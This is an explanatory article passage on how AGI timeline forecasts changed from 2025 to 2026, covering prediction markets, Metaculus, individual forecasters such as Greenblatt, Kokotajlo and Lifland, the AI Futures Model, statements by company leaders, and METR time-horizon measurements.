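The article that prompted the forum discussion had interpreted the price as a sign that traders expected Google to announce Gemini 3 in August. Readers suggested that GPT-5 had simply scored lower than Google already had, an explanation that fits the rules better. The article was then updated to reflect this. It remained uncertain whether OpenAI or another company would overtake Gemini before the end of the month.

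The podcast summary *Moonshots EP 186* (2025) described the reversal as a change in the expected leader "for 2025", but the August contract covered only a single moment about three weeks later.

A contract like this can't measure progress towards AGI because it only compares companies. The ranking might stay the same if every company's models doubled in ability, or if all progress stopped. For example, on 3 January, two weeks after the o3 preview, Polymarket gave Gemini an 83% chance of leading the same leaderboard at the end of the month and ChatGPT 13% (Mousterou, 2025). Excitement about OpenAI's research was near its height, but o3 was not yet on the leaderboard.

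Still, the August price reflected a real disappointment. Traders had thought GPT-5 would probably beat Gemini in the unadjusted vote, and it narrowly failed to. More people had money at stake in this market than in any of the AGI markets described here. The Google side alone had 3,554 traders and about $2 million of trading.

By June 2026 the favourite had changed again. Struct showed Anthropic with an 86% chance of having the best model at the end of that month and Google with 11%. For the end of August 2026, Orrery's *Will SpaceXAI have the best AI model at the end of August* listed OpenAI at about 2 cents, under rules based on a model's rank instead of its score.

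### Markets on AGI itself

Manifold's version of the general AI question hardly moved. Its expected date was mid-January 2036 in April 2025, exactly the same in December, and mid-May 2036 in April 2026, the latest value available. Metaculus's median for the same event meanwhile went from 2030 to 2033 and back to late 2032. Only 23 people had ever traded on Manifold's version, so the date probably held steady because of a lack of trading, not a settled opinion. The expected date is also an average, and because the market runs until 2100, a small chance of a very late arrival pulls it well past the median.

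A busier Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, stood at 29% in mid-March 2025, between the releases of GPT-4.5 and Llama 4. It would resolve "Yes" if industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived. One trader refused to bet on those terms because they considered industry experts biased. Another bet "No" because of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single system.

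When that market opened, Metaculus's median for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. In 2023 it had been January 2026, about 25 years earlier than forecasters had expected in early 2020, according to The Decoder. Both dates passed with the question still open. A well-judged median should be too early half the time, so one miss doesn't show that the forecast was poor, but it is a reason not to treat these dates as deadlines.

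Manifold also has a market called "AGI When?", which supplies the large clock on its AI page. *Will we get AGI before 2026?* explains that the market resolves when an AI passes a demanding Turing test, so the clock counts down to a test of conversation. Metaculus had a similar question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). In February 2025 its median forecast was February 2029, 14 months earlier than the median for Metaculus's general AI question at the time. The gap shows roughly how much time the model car and the other conditions added. No 2026 value is available for either Turing test question, and no dated 2025 price is available for a Kalshi contract on AGI.

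### Newcomers, locked-up money and wide ranges

A Metaculus median can move because new forecasters join, even if no one changes their mind. The general AI question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,800 by October, so roughly one in six had joined in between. Metaculus gave their forecasts more weight because they were recent. If critical coverage of GPT-5 attracted sceptics to the site, their forecasts alone would have moved the median to a later date. The published medians don't show how much of the change came from newcomers and how much from people revising their forecasts.

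Different questions also attract different forecasters, whose answers don't always fit together. At the end of October 2025, 332 forecasters expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to follow weakly general AI by a median of 32.8 months. Adding that to the weakly general median of October 2027 gives July 2030, almost three years before the site's median for general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, but a gap that large suggests that the groups disagreed or understood the terms differently. By the latest 2026 values, the median wait had fallen to 28.1 months and the gap to about ten months.

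Prediction markets have a different problem with distant events, because a trader's money is locked up until the contract pays. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives within eight years, and a trader thinks the chance is 50%. In a savings account earning 4% a year, 37 cents would grow to about 50 cents in that time, so buying the contract is only worthwhile below about 37 cents. Betting against AGI is likewise only worthwhile if that side costs less than about 37 cents, which means the contract itself is above about 63 cents. Between those prices, the trader has no reason to trade, and the price can stay wrong for years. Some markets reduce this problem by paying interest on money held in contracts. The problem barely affected the August contract, which locked up money for just over three weeks.

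A price may contain no information when few people trade. Orrery's list for August 2026 includes five placeholders, "Company A" to "Company E". Each is priced at 50 cents, which would imply a 50% chance of having the best model, but none has been traded.

The single dates that people quote also leave out how unsure forecasters are. Between February and the end of October 2025, the date by which Metaculus gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving moved two years later, the median date just over three years, and the 75% date seven years. Forecasters therefore became more pessimistic mostly about the distant future. By a rough interpolation, the chance of general AI by October 2028 fell from about 40% in February to 25% in October. That is a substantial fall, but forecasters still saw a one-in-four chance of AGI within three years. The latest 2026 values give a 25% chance that it arrives by March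 2028 and a 25% chance that it arrives after October 2036.

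## How forecasters and company leaders changed their stated timelines in 2025

A Metaculus median doesn't include the forecasters' reasons, but several people who forecast AI under their own names explained why they changed their minds in 2025. The disappointing releases were a fairly small part of their reasoning.

### Greenblatt's August update

Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who had argued with Patel about continual learning, revised his forecast shortly after GPT-5 came out, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He was forecasting when AI could fully automate AI research and development, a narrower event than AGI.

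At the start of 2025 he put the chance of reaching that point at about 25% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. In August he lowered these to about 15% and 45%. He had become much less worried about the next three years or so, but his view of the next seven had hardly changed.

In January he had thought it plausible that AI would improve extremely fast during 2025, because companies had only begun to scale up reinforcement learning. Such progress might have led by August to a time horizon of eight hours, a nearly perfect score on SWE-Bench Verified and 75% to 80% on Cybench. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

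Greenblatt estimated that time horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. But he thought a one-off jump with o3 could explain the faster pace, with progress since then closer to the historical average. He also saw GPT-5's apparently modest pre-training as some evidence that OpenAI expected weak returns from doing more.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

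Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. Anyone can turn that into a date by working out how many doublings separate today's horizon from a chosen target:

days needed = 170 × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

A time horizon of two weeks of work, or 80 working hours, at a 50% success rate is 35 times GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or about 5.1 doublings. At 170 days per doubling, reaching it would take 872 days from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025. That gives a date in the last week of December 2027, which matches Greenblatt's "around the start of 2028".

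He cared more about a harder target, a month of work (167 hours) at an 80% success rate, because he thought AI might begin to speed up AI research substantially at that level. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 25 minutes. A month of work is 400 times as long, so reaching it would take about 8.6 doublings, or four years, until August 2029.

The date when models reach month-long tasks depends heavily on how fast horizons grow. If horizons kept doubling every 135 days, as they had in 2025, models would reach such tasks in October 2028. At the long-run pace of 210 days, they would do so in July 2030. Uncertainty about GPT-5's horizon matters nearly as much. METR's interval for its 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes. Starting from the low end would make the date eight or nine months later, and starting from the high end would make it earlier by about the same amount.

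Greenblatt wasn't very confident in a four-year extrapolation. Companies would probably be adding compute more slowly by the end of it, which would delay the date. But horizons might also grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. There is good reason to expect this eventually, because someone who can manage a project lasting several months mostly has the skills for one lasting several years, so at some point a longer task stops being much harder. Greenblatt expected superexponential growth to make a big difference only after models could do month-long tasks.

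His median estimate was that automating research engineering would take about two years after AI could do month-long tasks, since benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. He then allowed between three months and a year and a half to automate the rest of AI research. Adding these to August 2029 gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033, which fits his 45% chance by the start of 2033.

By the same reasoning, he now thought full automation by 2029 was unlikely. For a reasonable chance of it, models would probably need to manage month-long tasks by the start of 2028. He calculated that the length of tasks they could manage would have to double every 96 days, and gave this a 25% chance. Even if they did reach month-long tasks by then, he expected the remaining steps to take well over a year. He thought full automation before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough that broke the existing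 trends.

The same evidence can be read the opposite way, because progress in 2025 was on or above the long-run trend. The trend had therefore not flattened soon after GPT-4, which makes it more reasonable to extend it into the 2030s. Greenblatt accepted this point but thought the absence of unusually fast progress outweighed it.

One reader asked Greenblatt whether he was overreacting to a single model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than impressive. Greenblatt replied, also on Redwood Research's site, that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the release had only prompted him to write it up. His writing from July supports this. He had already counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 as somewhat disappointing evidence about whether very fast progress was possible, and had guessed that GPT-5's time horizon would be 2 hours 45 minutes. The measured horizon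 was 28 minutes shorter, a small miss given METR's margin of error.

### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI stayed at 2027 from late 2022 to January 2025. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his later changes and the reasons he gave at the time.

In February he moved his forecast to 2028. His main reason was an argument by his colleague Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated when AI would master a benchmark and then added time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work. The slowdown in pre-training had probably made him more receptive to this argument.

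In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. They still disagreed about how likely superexponential growth was to make horizons double every 85 days, half Greenblatt's figure of 170. Kokotajlo put the chance at about 35%, and Greenblatt put it at 10% or 15%. At the faster rate, models would reach month-long tasks in August 2027. Greenblatt also expected a longer delay between those tasks and the automation of research engineering. These two differences account for much of the gap between their forecasts.

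By November, Kokotajlo gave his timeline as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". He wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario.

Lifland's median moved further, from 2031 in April to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. In July he cited corrections to the forecasting model the group had published with AI 2027, and METR's finding that AI tools had slowed experienced developers down. An outside critic writing as titotal had examined the forecasting model in detail. In November he cited early results from a replacement model. GPT-5 came out between those two revisions, but he didn't give it as a reason for either.

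These changes are modest compared with the two men's earlier ones. Kokotajlo's forecasts in 2018 implied a median of roughly 2070, and Lifland's median in 2021 was 2060. By 2025 both had shortened their timelines by decades, and they then lengthened them by a few years.

### The December 2025 model

At the end of December, the AI Futures Project published the replacement, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its first major milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human coders than stop using AI for coding.

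The calculation starts much as Greenblatt's does, by extending METR's trend to the time horizon an Automated Coder might need, which is a guess. The model then adjusts the trend for possible shortages of chips, money or staff, which would slow progress, and for AI that helps with research, which would speed it up. The authors also assume that time horizons grow superexponentially.

Once AI can do all the coding, the model's next stage covers "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. An AI with taste as good as the best human researcher's could automate AI research completely. In the last stage, the model estimates how quickly such an AI could improve itself. The results range from superintelligence within months to slow progress limited by the supply of chips.

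The group's earlier model had forecast a more demanding milestone, a superhuman coder. This is an AI as productive as a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. With median parameter values, the earlier model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 if horizons grew superexponentially, or September 2028 if exponentially. The new model, with Lifland's parameters, forecast one in December 2031.

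That is the source of the group's statement that its forecast for full coding automation had lengthened by "3-5 years". The announcement originally gave a difference of about three years, as in the version titled *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025).

The authors broke down the five-year difference, which compares the two superexponential versions:

| Change | Approximate delay |
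|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| Updated parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

Much of the two-year delay came from a mistake about diminishing returns. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas, and the old model had failed to allow for this properly. Suppose that a company needs 12 months to double the efficiency of its software, and that each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. If AI made its researchers twice as productive, the next three doublings would take 6, 9 and 13.5 months, or 28.5 months in total. The old model in effect assumed 6 months for each, or 18 in total. (These figures are invented.)

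The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before a superhuman coder existed. In that model, for example, if a superhuman coder would make research four times as fast, an AI halfway there would already make it twice as fast. In the new model, most of the speedup comes later. About half of this difference came from a bug in the old model's code, and the rest from an assumption that the authors now consider too optimistic.

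### How much of the delay was new evidence

Only about 0.6 of the five years clearly came from a measurement made in 2025, which showed that horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than the authors expected. That measurement leaves out Claude Opus 4.5, which had done well on the 50% measure. The slower growth in compute and staff may also partly reflect new information. But even if the full year attributed to that slower growth and all the parameter updates count as evidence, three of the five years came from changing how the model works.

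The authors also said that improving the model had changed their views more than new evidence had. If they had built the better model in April, it would have given a much later date then, so most of the revision is weak evidence about whether AI slowed down in 2025.

The new date also depends heavily on how horizons are assumed to grow. When Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth with exponential growth and left his other settings unchanged, the Automated Coder arrived five years later, in 2034, a delay as large as the whole revision. If horizons kept doubling about every four months, as they had recently, the date would be 2030 even with exponential growth.

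METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) raised the same problem. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing the one that controls superexponential growth could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's model has eight parameters and avoids the problem by not relying on time horizons in this way, though a simpler model can also leave out something important.

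Neither Lifland nor Kokotajlo adopted the model's output unchanged. With Lifland's settings, the model's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2030, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the old model and thought events had justified it. He gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085.

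Kokotajlo's intuition was that an Automated Coder was less than five years away, but he trusted the model more. He kept the model's median but widened the range, giving a 9% chance of drastic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. He was unimpressed by most arguments that AI progress was about to stall, because researchers had overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. He did take continual learning and AI's need for so much data seriously, but he wasn't sure that either problem had to be solved before AI could automate AI research. For example, a company might make up for slow learning by collecting experience from all the copies of a model that its customers were using.

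### How newspapers reported the new forecast

In January 2026 the Guardian reported the new model under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo's team had predicted that AI would code autonomously in 2027, but now expected this in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

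The AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers had compared the year it previously considered most likely with a new median, or with the new model's output. A median can be later than the most likely year, so comparing the two could make even an unchanged forecast look delayed.

Several of the articles had also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but they came from the settings of Lifland, who expected every milestone later than Kokotajlo did. A reader who compared 2034 with the title of AI 2027 might conclude that Kokotajlo had added seven years to his forecast. His median for AGI had moved from 2028 when the scenario came out to about 2030.

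The project also complained that some articles implied it had been confident about 2027. The Irish Examiner's version did mention that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines.

The authors accepted part of the blame because they hadn't prominently displayed their old medians or their new most likely year. The scenario's title also contributed to the problem. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, Lifland explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they mostly kept the original dates.

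They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default and wrote to each publication. One replied and denied that its article contained any error, according to a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

The newspapers were right, though, that both forecasters had moved their timelines later. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, told the Irish Examiner that many others had also pushed theirs back over the past year as they realised "how jagged AI performance is", meaning how uneven it is from one task to the next.

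### Altman drops the word and gives a date

Company leaders rarely publish probabilities, so it is harder to tell when they have changed their minds. When CNBC asked Sam Altman in August 2025 whether GPT-5 brought AGI any closer, he replied that AGI was "not a super useful term" (report republished by Newsio, 2025). Later that month, in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, Goldman (2025) contrasted this reply with Altman's January statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and described a wider retreat from talk of AGI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had said in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging the industry to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

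Altman's remark is weak evidence that he had changed his forecast, because he had made similar remarks when he was most optimistic. In an interview published on 5 January, he called AGI "a very sloppy term", as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported. In June he said that whether people declared AGI in 2026 or 2028 mattered far less than steady exponential progress, according to AI Magazine (2025).

Altman also had reasons to avoid the word "AGI" that were unrelated to timelines. OpenAI's contract restricted Microsoft's access to future technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly trying to remove that clause. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Goldman that Altman was trying to avoid regulation while continuing to build more powerful models.

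Asked during an October livestream when AGI would happen, Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and gave OpenAI's goal of having "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported. The company also aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026. In the interview published on 5 January, Altman had said that AGI would probably be developed during the coming presidential term, which meant by January 2029. The October goal was for a different milestone but fell within the same period, so his public statements don't show a move to later dates, despite the talk of a retreat.

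These were goals, and OpenAI attached no probability to them. Altman said the company might "totally fail", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the dates might be quite wrong. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had met the September goal. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

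### Anthropic keeps its forecast

Anthropic didn't change its forecast in 2025. In March it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By "powerful AI" it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use a computer in all the ways a person can. Jack Clark, a co-founder, confirmed in September that this was still roughly the company's view, according to Greenblatt, who examined the forecast that autumn for Redwood Research.

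Anthropic's level of confidence is unclear. On its website, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" such systems by then, but in the document it submitted, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It also wrote in the submission that powerful AI would be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt assumed that the company meant roughly a 50% chance by early 2027.

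His own estimate was 6%. He compressed the sequence of events in AI 2027 to fit Anthropic's date and see what would have to happen. AI would have to make the company's engineers nearly three times as productive by June 2026 and five times by September, then take over research engineering entirely by December. METR's trend implied much less progress by the end of 2026, with models completing 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time.

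Greenblatt had some sympathy for the reply that AI had gone from hardly being able to do this kind of software work to doing it fairly well in a year and a half, so another year and a half might be enough to automate it. People had also been using the time-horizon trend to make predictions for only a short time. This made him less certain, but he thought powerful AI by early 2027 would still be unlikely even if AI automated engineering by the end of 2026.

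Greenblatt also checked Dario Amodei's March prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He concluded that it had not come true, though he thought the share of code was a poor measure anyway. AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, yet in one set of results they estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster. He thought Anthropic should make more such predictions so that people could tell before 2027 whether it was on course. Clark made one the following May, giving a better than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

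Demis Hassabis's position is the least clear. Goldman quotes him telling reporters that the world was "on the cusp" of AGI, but the quote is undated and gives no year for AGI's arrival, so it can't be compared with his January estimate of three to five years.

### What each date referred to

| Who | Event | Earlier in 2025 | Later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | AI can do all AI research and development | 25% by start of 2029, 50% by start of 2033 (January) | 15% and 45% (August) |
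| Kokotajlo | AGI, meaning AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental work | Median of 2027 (January), then 2028 (February) | End of 2029 (August), then about 2030 (November) |
| Lifland | AGI, defined in the same way | Median of 2031 (April) | 2033 (July), then 2035 (November) |
| AI Futures Project's models | Superhuman coder | January 2027 or September 2028 (April) | December 2031 (December) |
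| Anthropic | "Powerful AI", at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 (March) | Unchanged (September) |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | No date | Goal of March 2028 (October) |
| Hassabis | AGI with all the cognitive abilities people have | 2028 to 2030 (January) | – |

OpenAI could meet its goal without contradicting Greenblatt's forecast, even though its target date is ten months before a date by which he gave full automation only a 15% chance. OpenAI later described its automated researcher as working under human supervision, while Greenblatt's definition of full automation required AI to work without people.

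Anthropic's disagreement with the forecasters is real. Greenblatt interprets Anthropic's "powerful AI" as AI that could fully automate AI research and do most other desk work. On that reading, Anthropic gave the earliest date in the table for one of the most demanding events. Lifland revised his forecast by four years, the most of anyone listed, and ended 2025 about eight years apart from Anthropic.

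## The return to shorter forecasts, November 2025 to December 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, about a month after Karpathy's interview on the decade of agents. Wiblin recalls that in December tens of thousands of programmers who used the model through Claude Code began eagerly telling others that agents now worked. Some posted whole games and apps that Claude had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt.

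METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*. GPT-5's horizon had been 2 hours 17 minutes in August, so the central estimates imply a doubling time of about 3.3 months. But the interval includes GPT-5's figure, so this measurement alone couldn't establish that progress had sped up. The upper end was so high partly because METR then had only 14 tasks that took people eight hours or more, too few to show where the model would start to fail.

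In December Karpathy wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer", and compared the new agents to a "powerful alien tool". Wiblin calls this a complete reversal, which seems too strong. Karpathy had already called agents "extremely impressive" in October, while complaining that they couldn't replace an intern. His December remarks were about programming and included no new date for an agent that could do an intern's whole job.

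Wiblin knew of no progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles that would explain the change. His best explanation was that more data, compute and reinforcement learning had made mistakes rarer at each step of a long task. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs, one at 99.5% finishes 61%, and one at 99.9% finishes 90%. At some point, giving the model the job becomes quicker than doing it oneself, so steady improvement can feel like a sudden change to users.

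The speed surprised specialists too. On 14 January, a METR researcher published forecasts for 2026. The following month, the researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative. By late February, the reaction to METR's latest results had gone "from feverish to panicked", according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026).

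### Which explanations of the pessimism survived

On 29 January 2026, Wiblin recorded an account of AGI timelines that explained why people had become pessimistic in 2025. He recorded another on 3 July, revisiting several of those reasons in light of new evidence.

Wiblin's argument about cost largely failed, and he withdrew it after Redwood Research's analysis. In January he had made a related argument, that a shortage of chips for reinforcement learning might slow progress in 2026. He wasn't confident in it, because companies had always found something else to scale when one method stopped producing gains. That argument did little better, and by July he thought AI was still improving as quickly as it had since reasoning models arrived.

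By May 2026 it was harder to argue that AI wasn't very useful, which had been another reason for pessimism. Patel had written that models were getting "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict", even as they became impressive much faster. In May, Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion. The cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by half since December, although better chips were available. Customers wouldn't pay this much for something useless, but their spending doesn't show how close AI is to doing whole jobs.

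Agents became useful without continual learning. But Patel's original claim was that a model can't replace an employee without learning on the job, and nothing in Wiblin's July account refutes that.

Of the arguments for longer timelines, the one that held up best was that AI's skill at checkable tasks transferred poorly to messy ones. In January Wiblin pointed out that if Opus 4.5 worked well on its own, it was because Anthropic had trained it specifically for such work. The general skill that people had hoped reasoning training would produce still hadn't appeared. In July he gave AI's poor results on messy work as his only major reason to expect AGI later.

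In January he would have been "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027, could imagine it in 2028 and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. In July he moved each of these about a year earlier, so 2028 became plausible.

### The AI Futures Project's April and August updates

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They explained in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR's revised tasks showed faster growth than the old ones, and that new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

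Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks at an 80% success rate. Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he also shortened the requirement to one-year tasks.

In a simplified calculation, lowering the target from three years to one removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings, which saves about six months at four months per doubling. If ten doublings then remained (an invented figure), completing each in 4 months instead of 5.5 would save another 15 months. The real model also lets growth speed up over time. The faster doubling time rested mainly on measurements, but the lower target was a judgement about how capable Opus 4.6 seemed, so only part of the change came directly from new data, as with the project's 2025 revisions.

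The August update moved the dates only slightly, but it added a method that avoids guessing what time horizon an Automated Coder needs. This method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months needed = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

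Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date around May 2028. The result depends heavily on whose account of current progress is used. Anthropic's employees had reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of only two months. Kokotajlo used a slower rate partly because other researchers he respected thought uplift was growing more slowly.

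Greenblatt was more cautious about these reports. He privately estimated that AI made AI research staff as a whole about 1.7 times as productive, and Kokotajlo took this estimate into account. In the title of an essay that Wiblin lists, Greenblatt wrote that his timelines would become much shorter if Mythos, Anthropic's latest model, had really made the company's staff four times as productive. This implies that he had not accepted that figure.

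### Horizons of up to 27 hours

By May 2026, METR's tests could no longer reliably measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

METR then built harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and that these were doubling about every 3.6 months. In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff had given a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, which it had, and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours, which it had not yet.

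Several outside analyses support the trend more than the exact figures. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Such an error affects every model, so it can leave the growth rate almost unchanged.

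*WeirdML Time Horizons* used a separate set of machine-learning problems and found that models' time horizons doubled every 4.8 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6's horizon on these problems was about 38 hours, compared with 14.5 hours for GPT-5, released six months earlier.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that doublings of a model's time horizon do not all represent equal progress. For AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the growth after GPT-4 look more impressive than it was. The effect matters less for progress since GPT-5, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes.

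### AI that speeds up AI research

The largest revision of 2026 came after METR examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution to research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

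Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Five days later, on 10 November, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo was the most optimistic about speed, but in his August version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ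 the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group now also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

They reached the new date in several ways. Simple extrapolations, including ones based on research skill and on how much of its own work Anthropic had automated, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also ran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution had reached 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date in those was February 2027. This result is the least convincing, because it comes from a small and unusual share of the model's runs, and the group had not yet worked out why the model had been so wrong.

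The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation of Anthropic's speed-up in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning training. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025. Each company had sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic might simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. If so, there is less reason to expect the acceleration to be self-reinforcing.

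Wiblin had seen little sign of such a feedback loop in July. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos heavily in their research for two months, but their next model showed only the usual rate of progress. METR's estimate is stronger evidence because METR had more recent data and far better access, but two months of ordinary progress and a heavily redacted report leave a lot of room for disagreement.

### Mathematics and Patel's change of mind

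In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a well-known puzzle in geometry. Wiblin explained that the model had worked through possible approaches one by one, then combined existing ideas from distant branches of mathematics in a proof that a person would have found very tedious. The result hadn't changed his timeline, and he was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in a subject that suits it so well.

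By September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, had accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI could solve major open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. When o1 came out in 2024, Noam Brown had given a proof of it as an example of an answer worth paying a lot for.

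A week before that proof, Dwarkesh Patel had announced a much shorter forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

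Whether results in mathematics should count for so much depends on what one expects AI research to involve. Researchers can test some ideas quickly, such as a faster way to train a small model, much as a computer can check a proof. But they may wait months to learn whether a new research direction was worth pursuing. Results in mathematics are good evidence that AI will master work that can be tested quickly, but weaker evidence about its ability to choose research directions.

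### What larger pre-training runs achieved

In 2025 nobody outside the AI companies could see what a model as large as GPT-4.5 would do with good reasoning training. Claude Mythos came closer to being a test of this.

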